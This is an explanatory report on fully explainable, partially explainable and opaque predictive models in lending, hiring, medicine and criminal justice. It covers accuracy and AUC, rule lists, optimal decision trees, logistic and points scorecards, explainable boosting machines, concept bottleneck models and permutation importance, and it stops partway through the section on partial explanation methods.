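# Fully explainable, partially explainable and fully opaque AI models: accuracy, bias detection and choosing between them

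## The three levels and how to tell which one a system belongs to

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use AI models to help them decide who gets a loan, which applicants to interview, whether a scan shows a tumour and how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Most of these systems are predictive models, which take facts about a case, such as a person's income, debts and late payments, and estimate something nobody yet knows for certain, such as the chance that the person will fail to repay. Predictive models range from a few rules that fit on a card to millions or billions of numbers that no person could read through. This difference affects how much the deployer (the organisation that chooses the model and acts on its estimates) and the decision subject (the person about whom the organisation decides) can check, correct or dispute.

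### Training, testing and three measures of performance

Builders of a predictive model start from past cases whose outcomes they know, such as old loans marked as repaid or defaulted. A training algorithm then adjusts the model until its estimates fit those outcomes closely. Because a flexible enough model can achieve a close fit by simply storing the answers, builders set some cases aside before training and test the model on those. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, use "predictive accuracy" to mean performance on data the model had no access to during training. As Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, builders typically split a single pool of cases at random. The test result therefore indicates how well the model handles more cases of the same sort. It is a much weaker guide to performance after a recession, or after applicants have learned what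 raises their score.

Accuracy, in the narrow sense, is the share of test cases that a model classifies correctly. It misleads when one outcome is rare. If 100 of 1,000 borrowers default, a model that labels every borrower safe is 90 percent accurate but useless to a lender, because it identifies none of the defaulters.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures ranking instead. Pick one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, both at random. The AUC is the chance that the model gave the defaulter the higher risk score, with a tie counting as half:

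AUC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

Here s₁ is the score of the random defaulter and s₀ is the score of the random repayer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model that labels everyone safe produces only ties, so its AUC is 0.5 despite 90 percent accuracy.

A model is well calibrated if its estimates match actual rates, so that about 20 percent of the borrowers it assigns a 20 percent risk do default. A model can rank borrowers well and still be poorly calibrated. If every estimate were halved, the order of the borrowers and the AUC would stay the same, but the lender would see a 10 percent risk for borrowers of whom 20 percent will default. This kind of error is a problem for a lender who sets interest rates from the estimates, but not for an employer who only wants the ten strongest applications.

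### Full, partial and almost no explanation

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 members of the public, spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made them less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that the jurors compared three systems in four settings: stroke diagnosis, kidney transplants, recruitment and criminal justice.

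System A was an expert system, a program that applies rules people have written from specialist knowledge. A person can always trace its reasoning from start to end. System B was a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, each trained on a different random portion of the data. A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in an answer. People can find out which variables are important to a forest's decisions but not how those variables affect them. System C used deep learning, in which data pass through many layers of simple calculations whose settings come from training, and it offered almost no explanation.

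With a **fully explainable model**, a person can trace every output back to the inputs using the model itself, not an approximation of it. With a **partially explainable model**, a person can tell which inputs matter, overall or in a single case, but not exactly how they combine. With a **fully opaque model**, neither its users nor the people it is used to assess can get a reliable account of how it reached an output, however accurate it is.

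The last three words depart from the juries' set-up, in which system A was less accurate than a human expert, system B as accurate and system C more accurate. Van der Veer and colleagues state that they chose these figures to give jurors clear choices, not necessarily to match real systems. The jurors mostly preferred accuracy in the medical settings and favoured explanation more in the other two. A fully explainable model also does not have to come from rules written by hand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) presents a model of reoffending with three rules about age and past crimes. It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm found it in data.

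The belief that accuracy falls steadily as explainability rises owes much to a chart from the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides for prospective bidders, plotted about a dozen techniques by prediction accuracy and explainability. Deep learning was shown as the most accurate and least explainable, and decision trees as the reverse. Neither axis has a scale, and one is labelled "Explainability (notional)". Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, also call the picture a "notional graph". DARPA drew it to illustrate the problem it wanted to fund research on. Rudin is harsher and calls the chart an example of "blind belief" in the myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. The chart is not based on data, and Rudin doubts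 that anyone could choose the algorithms for a fair version, since comparing a 1984 tree method with a 2018 deep network would prove little.

Other authors drew similar rankings. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, merged several rankings into one curve that runs from deep networks down through ensembles (models that pool many smaller models), support vector machines and decision trees to linear regression. They found that the rankings broadly agreed on the order, but they found no validation of it, either on real data or with users. In their own experiments with users, the trade-off between accuracy and explainability was much less gradual than the curve and varied with the complexity of the data. Grote and Buchholz know of no proof that a general trade-off exists. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) still print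 a version of the chart in *Transparent AI*, a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto. A technique's place on such a chart is therefore no evidence about the accuracy gap, which is the difference on unseen cases between the best explainable model and the best model of any kind for the same task. Finding that gap requires measuring it on the task in question.

### What it takes to follow a model

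"A person can trace it" can describe more than one test. Lipton showed that people who call a model transparent may mean any of three things.

The strictest test is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A three-line rule list passes. Lipton adds that no family of models passes automatically, because a linear model with many inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

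Decomposability requires each part of the model to have an intuitive meaning. For example, a node in a decision tree might read "diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model might represent the strength of the link between one input and the outcome. The inputs must also be meaningful, which excludes models that use anonymised or heavily processed inputs.

Lipton's remaining sense, algorithmic transparency, is about training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, even on data nobody has yet seen, but they have no comparable guarantee for deep learning.

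A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. A decision tree with three questions about inputs named V7, V12 and V31 is simulatable because anyone can work through it by hand, but people who don't know what those names stand for can't understand the questions. In a linear model that adds up weights for 5,000 words in a job application, each weight is easy to understand and the training is mathematically well behaved, but no recruiter could do the sum by hand or keep the whole model in mind.

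Later writers have blurred the scheme. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), which shares its title with Gunning's slides, treats the senses as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The tree with the unnamed inputs is a counterexample under Lipton's definitions. The meaning of "algorithmic transparency" has also shifted from how the model is trained to the procedure the model itself follows. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) requires only that a user can inspect the model by mathematical analysis, and gives the example of a nearest-neighbour model, which finds the most similar past case and copies its label. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) likewise applies the term to an open mathematical process from input to output. That standard is easy to meet, and a buyer told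 that a product is "algorithmically transparent" should ask which meaning the seller intends.

A fully explainable model must be simulatable (a person can do its steps) and decomposable (the person knows what each step is about). Even then, the steps describe the model, not the world. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a linear model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Every step is visible in both versions, but a reader who took the weight for the vaccine's effect would be wrong in at least one of them.

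### Complexity, secrecy and the reader's training

Opacity depends on the reader as well as the model. Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity. A company or state may keep a model secret. A reader may lack the training to understand code or mathematics. Or the model may operate at a scale and in a form that does not match human reasoning, so that even an expert with full access cannot follow it.

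Each source of opacity calls for a different remedy. Disclosure removes secrecy but not complexity. Plain language or an expert adviser helps readers who lack technical training. If the model is too complex to understand, the deployer must either use a different one or accept an approximate explanation. Rudin uses "black box" for both functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend and proprietary ones. Both are opaque to the person affected, but using one term for them obscures which remedy is needed. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is opaque to defendants because its owner does not publish it. A formula with four terms would be just as opaque to them if its owner kept it secret, but publishing it would make it fully explainable.

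A large decision tree can be too big to understand as a whole even when each decision is easy to follow. Suppose a lender publishes a tree with 2,000 leaves and 1,999 yes-or-no questions, which is more than anyone will absorb. If the tree is evenly balanced, a single application passes through only about eleven of those questions, since eleven doublings give 2,048 endpoints. Lipton suggested that simulatability might have two subtypes, one based on the size of the tree and the other on the length of a single path. An applicant can follow the path that led to a refusal, but a regulator who wants to know how the lender treats self-employed people in general would have to work through a tree that is too large to read in practice.

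### Auditable is a separate property

A system is auditable if independent testers can check it against stated criteria because they have the necessary access, records and outcome data. The model doesn't have to be readable. Lipton observes that the common performance measures need only the predictions and the true outcomes, so a tester can compute them for any model trained on labelled cases. For example, a hospital could run a fully opaque image classifier on several thousand stored scans with confirmed diagnoses and compare its AUC for men and for women.

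An explainable model is not necessarily auditable. Someone who can recalculate a credit score by hand still needs repayment records to tell whether people with that score repay as often as the lender assumes. A deployer can therefore provide or neglect the conditions for an audit at any level of explainability.

The two properties also serve different people. An audit can show that a model errs equally often for two groups, yet leave a rejected applicant with no idea why they were rejected. Reading a model can also reveal things that testers would find only if they thought to look for them. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to weigh it separately, but many may not know that COMPAS omits it. In a published scorecard, the omission would be plain from the list of items. An outside tester would discover it only by varying the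 charge and seeing that the score did not change.

### Placing a system

Four questions are usually enough to place a system:

1. To whom does the explanation go: the developer, the deployer's staff, a regulator or the decision subject?
2. What access does that person have: the model itself, only its outputs, or a letter?
3. Does the explanation cover the whole model or a single case?
4. Is it exact, or does it approximate what the model computes?

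Most of the overstated claims fail the fourth question. A post-hoc explanation of an output comes from a separate method applied after training, and it may not match the model's own computation. Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model, which would then need no explaining. An explanatory model that agrees with the original in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the reader does not know which ones.

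| System | Most that a reader can get | Whole model or single case | Exact or approximate | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points scorecard, published | The full sum, open to anyone with the points and their own data | Both | Exact | Fully explainable |
| Boosted-tree credit model | The inputs that weighed most, for staff with access to the model | Both | Approximate on how inputs combine | Partially explainable |
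| Deep image classifier | A map of the influential areas of the image | Single case | Approximate | Fully opaque |
| Large language model | Reasons written by the model | Single case | Unknown fidelity | Fully opaque |

The new score from the German credit agency SCHUFA is a current example of a points scorecard. *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reported its launch in March. The score runs from 100 to 999 and, according to SCHUFA, is the sum of the points earned on twelve criteria. PwC Legal says that a record free of payment disruptions earns 264 points, and that the previous method used about 250 data points. SCHUFA says that people can do the calculation themselves without statistical knowledge. On all four questions, the score belongs at the fully explainable level.

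The points show how the total is reached, but not why the agency chose its criteria. The consumer federation vzbv (2026) quotes a person whose rating fell to "good" although they could identify no change in their finances, and who found the drop neither transparent nor justified. According to the SAFE Finance Blog's summary of a European Court of Justice ruling on credit scoring, neither a complex formula nor a detailed step-by-step description is sufficient for the person scored, and the court suggested showing how different data would have changed the result. By the company's count in SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, only about a quarter of the firms that used its older industry scores have switched to the new one. Banks also combine the score with other information, so the loan decision may belong to a different level of explainability than the score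 itself.

A **boosted-tree credit model** is partially explainable. Boosting builds small trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the sum of those before it. A lender's model might have 500 trees, and an applicant's score is the sum of one small number from each. An analyst with the model file could check that sum, but it doesn't show how income and debt work together, because income may appear in hundreds of the trees' questions, each time alongside different inputs. The analyst can rank the inputs across all applications or divide one applicant's score among them. The builder can make the model fully explainable by limiting each tree to one input, because the trees then add up to one curve per input, which a person can read.

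**Image classifier.** The usual aid is a saliency map, which highlights the areas of the image that most influence the output. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look nearly the same. A radiologist can see from the map which area the network used, but not how it interpreted that area. Lipton adds that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. An ordinary deep classifier is therefore fully opaque even when the vendor supplies maps. Some networks are built differently. Grote and Buchholz describe one for mammograms that compares parts of the image with typical examples it has learned, which gives physicians some of the reasoning as well as the location.

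**Large language model.** An employer can ask a large language model to rate a job application and give reasons, but the rating is fully opaque. The reasons are also generated text and, as Lipton warned about systems trained to put their decisions into words, may be plausible without being faithful. Many deployers can also reach the model only through a vendor's interface, which keeps its workings secret. Downloading an open model removes the secrecy but not the complexity. An employer can still use the language model only to extract facts from each application, such as years of experience or a required licence, and then score those facts with a published scorecard. The extraction remains opaque, but a person can check each fact against the application, and anyone can follow the scoring.

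## Building a fully explainable model

A fully explainable model has to be small enough for a person to follow, which makes it harder to train. One poor choice matters a great deal in a model with four rules but hardly matters in a model with thousands of parameters, where other choices make up for it. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) observe in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* that shortcut methods tend to produce models that are either inaccurate or too large to read. Much of the work on explainable models is therefore about finding the best model that is short enough to read.

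### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The reader starts at the top, and the first statement that fits the case gives the prediction. The three-rule model of reoffending that Rudin presented came from a search algorithm called CORELS, which Angelino and colleagues ran on records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will reoffend within two years if the person is:

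1. a man aged 18 to 20;
2. failing that, aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
3. failing that, anyone with more than three prior offences.

The list predicts no reoffending for everyone else. It is about as accurate as COMPAS on these data, and readers can see its oddities. A 22-year-old with three prior offences falls under the second rule and is predicted to reoffend, but at 24, with the same record, that person matches no rule and is predicted not to. The first rule applies only to men, and a court can decide whether to use such a rule.

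CORELS starts with a set of candidate conditions, such as "aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences", and builds lists from them one rule at a time. A list's score is its error rate on the training cases plus a penalty for length, so lower is better. For each unfinished list, the algorithm calculates the lowest score that any completed version could reach. If a finished list already has a lower score, CORELS discards the unfinished list and every list that begins with it. Once it has examined or ruled out every possible list, the best one left is provably optimal. CORELS usually finds this list in seconds, then takes up to about ten minutes to complete the proof.

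The proof covers only the training data and the candidate conditions supplied. Angelino and colleagues also warn that the rules are predictive, not causal, so they cannot be used to work out what would stop someone from reoffending.

### Greedy and optimal decision trees

A decision tree and a rule list can express the same models, but there are far more trees of a given depth than lists, so searching for the best tree is harder. Most software avoids this search by training trees greedily, with methods such as CART, which dates from 1984. The algorithm tries every yes-or-no question and keeps the one that best separates, say, defaulters from repayers. It then repeats this within each of the two groups until it reaches a size limit or has nothing left to separate. A common measure of how mixed a group is is its entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p is the share of defaulters. Entropy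 is zero if everyone or nobody in the group defaults, and highest for an even mix.

Greedy training is fast, but it never revisits an earlier question. Suppose salaried borrowers default only on long loans and self-employed borrowers only on short ones, with equal numbers in all four groups. Splitting by either employment or loan length alone produces two groups that each have a 50% default rate. Neither question improves the predictions by itself, so a greedy algorithm may start with an irrelevant one, although the two together predict every outcome. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) shows a CART tree with 16 leaves and an optimised tree with nine for Monk 2, a standard test dataset.

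Optimal methods compare whole trees. GOSDT, which Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced, minimises

error + λ × number of leaves

where the error is the share of training cases the tree gets wrong and λ is a penalty that the builder sets. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it cuts the error by more than one percentage point.

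Like CORELS, GOSDT rules out whole families of models at once. Suppose the best tree so far scores 0.25, and a half-built tree has four leaves, of which the final ones misclassify 22 percent of all cases. Even if further questions sorted the remaining cases perfectly, the score could not fall below 0.26 (0.22 for the errors plus 0.04 for the four leaves), so the algorithm discards the tree and all its extensions. GOSDT also stores its result for each subset of cases, because different series of questions often lead to the same subset.

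The main benefit of optimal trees is that they are smaller. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) compared optimal and greedy trees on 109 datasets. At the same maximum depth, optimal trees were more accurate on unseen cases, by 1.3 percentage points at depth three and 1.7 at depth five. Greedy trees with no depth limit did slightly better than the depth-five optimal trees but were five times as large. Adding data did not close the gap in size. On artificial data generated from a tree with eight leaves, both methods eventually made no errors, but the greedy method needed 11 leaves.

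Computing time is the main obstacle to building optimal trees. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) puts their practical limit at a depth of about four on most datasets. In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) found that greedy choices hurt performance most near the top of a tree and little near the leaves. Their algorithm therefore searches thoroughly at the top and greedily further down, which makes it over 100 times faster than earlier optimal methods with a negligible loss of performance. The algorithm could also help people understand the trees. Babbar and colleagues cite earlier research in which users found trees with fewer leaves easier to understand and, for the same number of leaves, preferred deep trees to shallow ones.

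### A loan score from logistic regression

Rules and trees sort people into groups and treat everyone in a group alike. Logistic regression instead adds up weights, one for each input, and converts the total into a probability. A small loan score might look like this:

score = −2.0 + 0.8 × (missed payments) + 0.6 (if debt is high) − 0.5 (if employment is long)

risk of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

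| Item | This applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −2.0 |
| Missed payments | Two | +1.6 |
| Debt | High | +0.6 |
| Employment | Recent job | 0 |
| Score | | 0.2 |

A score of 0.2 corresponds to a risk of about 55 percent. The last column shows the reasons. The missed payments raise the score most, high debt raises it further, and a recent job does not lower it.

The table also shows what would change the outcome. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 50 percent, or a score above zero. With lower debt, the applicant would score −0.4, a risk of 40 percent. With long employment and the debt unchanged, the score would be −0.3 and the risk 43 percent. One fewer missed payment would reduce the risk to 35 percent, but the applicant can't undo a missed payment. The applicant's most practical option is to reduce the debt. These results are exact and don't require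 a separate explanation method.

The weights act on the odds of default. Each missed payment multiplies those odds by e^0.8, or about 2.2, whatever the other inputs are, but the change in probability depends on the starting probability. For someone with low debt and a recent job, the first missed payment raises the probability of default from 12 to 23 percent. For the applicant in the table, the second missed payment raised it from 35 to 55 percent.

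To train the model, an algorithm looks for the weights that make the known outcomes as likely as possible. For each past loan, it takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, and it minimises the total. If a borrower defaults, a predicted default probability of 55 percent adds 0.6 to the total and one of 5 percent adds 3.0, so confident mistakes increase the total the most.

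### Scoring systems with whole numbers

Staff can add whole-number points without a calculator. These scoring systems are old, and *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) traces them back to the criminologist Burgess's parole score, which ran from 0 to 21 points. Doctors use one called CHADS₂ to estimate stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat. It gives two points for a past stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older.

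Rounding the weights of a logistic regression is the obvious way to build such a score, but it can badly distort the model. In the loan score, 0.8 and 0.6 both round to 1, so a missed payment and high debt would count the same. Multiplying the weights by five before rounding gives 4, 3 and −2.5. This preserves their order, but the builder still has to choose between −2 and −3 for long employment, and a different multiplier might fit better.

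FasterRisk automates these choices. It first selects a small set of inputs and fits decimal weights to them. It then finds other sets of inputs that fit nearly as well. For each set it tries a range of multipliers and rounds the weights one by one, checking how each step affects the overall fit. The whole process takes minutes. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) introduced an earlier method, RiskSLIM, which looks for a provably optimal score but, according to Liu and colleagues, works poorly on larger problems.

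One of their examples estimates the chance that a breast lesion is malignant in patients having a biopsy. It gives 4 points for an irregular shape, 2 for a spiculated (spiky) margin and 3 for an age of 60 or over. It subtracts 2 for an oval shape and 5 for a circumscribed (sharply defined) margin. A 65-year-old whose lesion is irregular but sharply defined scores 4 − 5 + 3 = 2, which the score's table converts to a risk of 50 percent. At 55, the same patient would score −1, a risk of 28.6 percent. The AUC on unseen cases was 0.853. A second score from the same data leaves out the oval shape and adds a point for being 45 or over. Its AUC was 0.859, close enough to the first that a hospital can choose between them on medical grounds.

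### Additive models and how an EBM learns its curves

In the loan score, the fifth missed payment adds as much as the first. An additive model drops this restriction by giving each input a curve instead of a single weight:

g(E[y]) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a loan is the probability of default. The link function g converts it to a scale on which contributions add up, such as the logarithm of the odds. The constant b is the starting value, and fᵢ is the curve for input i. Each fᵢⱼ is an optional term for a pair of inputs, which a reader can view as a heat map. If every fᵢ is a straight line and there are no pair terms, the model is a logistic regression.

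The explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns the curves with small decision trees. Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, describe the basic procedure:

1. Divide each numerical input into bins with roughly equal numbers of cases, and set its curve to zero in every bin.
2. Train a very small tree to predict the outcome from the first input alone.
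3. Multiply the tree's outputs by a small learning rate, such as 0.01, and add them to that input's curve.
4. Calculate the residuals, which are the part of each outcome that the curves do not yet predict.
5. Train a small tree on the next input to predict the residuals, and add it to that input's curve in the same way.
6. After the last input, go back to the first and repeat the cycle, for example 300 times.

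*InterpretML* (2019), which presents the free software library that includes the EBM, explains that the learning rate is kept low so that the order of the inputs does not matter. Suppose, leaving the link function aside, that 10 percent of all borrowers default but 30 percent of those with missed payments do. The first tree finds this gap of 20 percentage points but adds only 0.2 of a point to the curve for missed payments. When a tree is then fitted to debt, 19.8 points are still unexplained, so if the same people also tend to have high debt, part of the gap is added to each input's curve. With a high learning rate, nearly all of it would be added to the curve of whichever input came first.

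After fitting the single curves, the algorithm ranks the possible pairs of inputs and adds the most useful ones. Each curve is a table of numbers, so the individual trees are no longer needed. According to InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the model predicts by looking up one number per term, adding them and applying the link function. This calculation is also the explanation for each case, as in the loan table.

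Experts can also correct a curve by hand. For example, a lender may want the risk never to fall as missed payments rise. InterpretML's documentation for *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* recommends making this correction after training, because an algorithm constrained during training may compensate through a correlated input, where the violation is harder to see. Since February 2024, the library has by default smoothed the curves and mixed the regular cycle through the inputs with greedy steps that update the most promising input. This can improve accuracy but may alter the curves, so a deployer who retrains an old EBM with new software should compare the old and new curves.

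### How the families compare

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (January 2026) is the broadest comparison of these families. It covers sixteen explainable methods on 216 real datasets, with nine methods for predicting numbers and seven for yes-or-no classification. Four types of model appear in both groups, which leaves twelve distinct types. The researchers tuned each method separately on each dataset and kept the models small, for example by limiting ordinary decision trees to a depth of six.

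For numerical predictions, such as a price or a length of stay, EBMs came first, followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula that fits the data. The difference in their raw scores was not statistically significant. Linear models were near the bottom. The order mostly held when the test cases had different outcomes from the training cases, although ordinary trees and polynomial formulas fell in the ranking.

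The methods had no such ranking on classification tasks, which include most lending, hiring and reoffending decisions. EBMs did slightly better than the others and naive Bayes, a simple probability method, did badly, but the remaining methods' results overlapped. The researchers tried to predict the best method from a dataset's size, balance and complexity, but could not. A lender therefore has little choice but to train several types of model and compare them on its own data.

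GOSDT was, if anything, slightly less accurate than ordinary trees here, but its trees had far fewer nodes. This fits van der Linden and colleagues' finding that the advantage is mainly in size. GOSDT also took about 100 times as long to train as an ordinary tree. That is rarely a serious problem for a model that a bank retrains once a year, but it matters to a team that wants to try hundreds of versions. The study compares explainable models only with one another, so it doesn't estimate the accuracy gap between them and other models.

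### Where readability fails

Correlated inputs can mislead even a reader who traces every step correctly, as with the vaccination weight in Lipton's flu example. In the extreme case where two inputs are always equal, x₁ = x₂, the formulas 0.8x₁, 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ and 1.6x₁ − 0.8x₂ give identical predictions. Yet x₂ appears irrelevant in the first, harmful in the second and protective in the third. All three formulas are fully explainable, but we cannot tell from the data which is right.

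Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show that the problem also arises when the inputs are different but related. They generated data in which three of seven inputs directly affected the outcome, and trained an additive model on those three. They then trained a second model, replacing one of the three with an input that had helped to generate it but had no direct effect on the outcome. The typical error barely changed, from 0.528 to 0.539, although the second model attributes part of the outcome to an input that does not directly affect it. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts several well-fitting models instead of one. The reasons given to a refused applicant could depend on which of two equally accurate models was used.

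Length is another problem. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) points out that an EBM with 300 inputs has at least 300 terms. Each curve is readable, but the whole model is not simulatable, so it is not fully explainable despite its name.

Pairwise terms add to the reader's work. In a bicycle rental example from *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), a reader has to combine one curve with seven heat maps to see the effect of the time of day. The paper proposes a model called CALM, which replaces the heat maps with separate curves for different conditions. The time of day gets one curve for working days, with peaks at commuting hours, and another for days off, with a broad peak around midday. On 24 datasets, CALM never did worse than an additive model without pairs, and it matched or beat an EBM with pairs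 on more than half. It needed about eight extra curves. In a study, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from CALM's curves than from heat maps.

An input from an opaque model also limits how explainable a scorecard is. A lender might add 1.2 to the loan score when a vendor's fraud rating is above 0.7. The lender can still show exactly how the score adds up, but can't tell an applicant why their rating is 0.74. The scorecard is then only as explainable as the fraud rating, at least for applicants whose result depends on it.

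### Images and text

No one can write a useful rule about a single pixel, so explainable models for images and text need to work with something larger. A concept bottleneck model uses named concepts. One network estimates whether each concept is present in the image, and a simple second model calculates the result from those estimates alone. The breast-lesion score could serve as the second model, with a network supplying the shape and margin that a radiologist would otherwise record. For text, a language model can fill the first network's role by extracting facts from job applications for a scorecard.

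A person can correct the concepts the network detects before the model uses them to calculate the score. If the network detects a sharply defined margin for the 65-year-old patient and the radiologist disagrees, the radiologist can remove that item, which raises the score from 2 to 7 and the risk from 50 to 71.4 percent. However, someone has to label the concepts in many training images, and the model cannot use any sign of disease that is missing from the list.

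In practice, it may use one anyway. Networks usually report a concept as a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. Suppose the builders train both parts together, and images from one hospital's scanner include more cancers. The network may learn to report 0.6 instead of 1.0 for a sharply defined margin whenever it detects that scanner. This shrinks the deduction from 5 points to 3 and raises the risk from 50 to 64.8 percent. The reader sees a slightly uncertain margin, but the number also contains information about the scanner. This is called concept leakage, and it can make a model look more accurate than its concepts justify.

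Builders can reduce leakage by training the concept network first, freezing it and passing only yes-or-no answers to the final predictor. An auditor can check for leakage by rounding the concept values and testing the model again. If accuracy drops sharply, the decimals probably carried information that the concept names do not describe.

Prototype models make comparisons instead. During training, the network stores typical parts of images, such as the edge of a known tumour. For a new image, it measures how closely each area resembles each stored part, multiplies the similarities by weights and adds up the results. The mammogram network that Grote and Buchholz describe works this way. A doctor can look at the matching pairs and judge whether they make medical sense. However, the network measures similarity using its internal representation of the images, so two areas that it rates as similar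 may share a texture or brightness that means nothing to the doctor.

With both designs, a person can follow how the model calculates the result from the concepts or similarities, but not how it derives them from the pixels or words. Both designs are more explainable than an ordinary deep network with a saliency map, but not fully explainable.

### Neural networks and foundation models for tabular data

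Neural networks are easier to make explainable on tabular data because the columns already have names. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) first trains an ordinary network, then uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first one's internal signals as a larger set of features, only some of which are active in any one case. For each feature, an algorithm looks for a short rule that describes the cases in which it is strongly active. The prediction is a weighted sum of the features.

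XNNTab had an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.700 on a dataset of 1,000 German credit applications, against 0.701 for plain logistic regression. It did better than logistic regression on the other six datasets, sometimes by a wide margin. XNNTab is partially explainable in this report's terms, although Elhadri and colleagues call it fully interpretable. Its rules are labels that the researchers attach afterwards, and many fit poorly. In an income dataset, one feature's rule covers 76 percent of the cases in which the feature is strongly active, and another's covers only 24 percent. A reader also has to consider 19 active features for a typical credit decision, and 115 in a dataset on forest cover.

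Foundation models for tables, a newer challenge, are large networks already trained on many datasets, often artificial ones. A user supplies past cases with known outcomes and a new case, and the network predicts the new outcome without further training. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replace the last, opaque step of such a network with a weighted average of the past outcomes. In the simplest version, the model finds the most similar past cases and gives them equal weight. For example, if it uses five past borrowers and three of them defaulted, the predicted risk of default is 60 percent. On 55 datasets, the method performed about as well as existing foundation models.

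A loan officer can look up the five borrowers who determined the result and check whether the comparison is fair. But the network determines which borrowers count as similar, and its measure of similarity is as hard to interpret as that of a prototype model for images. The officer therefore can't tell which facts about the applicant led to the selection of those five.

A model can be fully explainable even if an opaque model helped to train it, as long as the opaque model isn't used for prediction. Miftachov and colleagues also describe GAMformer, a foundation model from 2024 that estimates the curves of an additive model in a single pass. CALM likewise uses an opaque model to find the conditions under which an input needs a separate curve, and then fits the curves to the data. Both methods produce curves that a person can read and add up, and the opaque model plays no part in scoring an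 applicant. It can still limit the result, since CALM cannot find an interaction that its opaque model missed.

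## Explaining a model in part

A lender that replaces a single decision tree with a random forest or boosted trees usually does so for accuracy. Its staff can no longer follow a decision from start to end, but they can still learn a good deal about the model. The methods in this section all do this by running the model on altered cases and recording how its output changes.

### Why nobody can follow an ensemble by hand

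Each tree in a random forest is readable, and a person could answer the roughly 5,000 questions in 500 trees and average the results. As with the boosted-tree credit model, this would confirm the arithmetic but wouldn't give the applicant a reason, because an income above €30,000 may lower the predicted risk in one tree and raise it in another.

Merging the trees doesn't help. A tree with eight leaves sorts applicants into eight groups. Combining it with another such tree can produce 64 groups, one for each pair of leaves, and ten trees allow more than a billion combinations (8¹⁰). Many of these are impossible, since no income is both above €40,000 and below €30,000, but there may still be far more groups than applicants. Merging boosted trees has the same problem.

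*Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, classes random forests and other ensembles as "black box" models, along with neural networks. It recommends that organisations using these models add explanation tools and tell both their staff and the people affected that the tools do not give a full picture. The missing information varies by tool.

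### Which inputs matter across all cases

**Permutation importance** measures how much a model's performance depends on one input. A tester calculates the AUC on unseen cases, then shuffles one column, such as missed payments, so that each applicant gets someone else's value. If the AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.72, the importance of missed payments is 0.08. The shuffle is random, so testers should repeat it several times and report how much the result varies.

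The number does not show whether missed payments raise or lower the predicted risk. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) points out that it also mixes an input's own effect with the effects it has in combination with other inputs. If missed payments matter only for people with high debt, shuffling either column destroys the joint effect, so that effect is counted for both inputs.

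An input can also affect a model's output without improving its performance. Molnar and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict a random number from 20 columns of other random numbers. Permutation importance on unseen cases correctly showed that none of the columns helped prediction. Average Shapley values (explained below) showed that the model was still using some of them, because it had learned chance patterns in the training data. A bank that wants to drop useless inputs should therefore use permutation importance, but one that wants to know whether its model relies on postcodes should measure their effect on the output.

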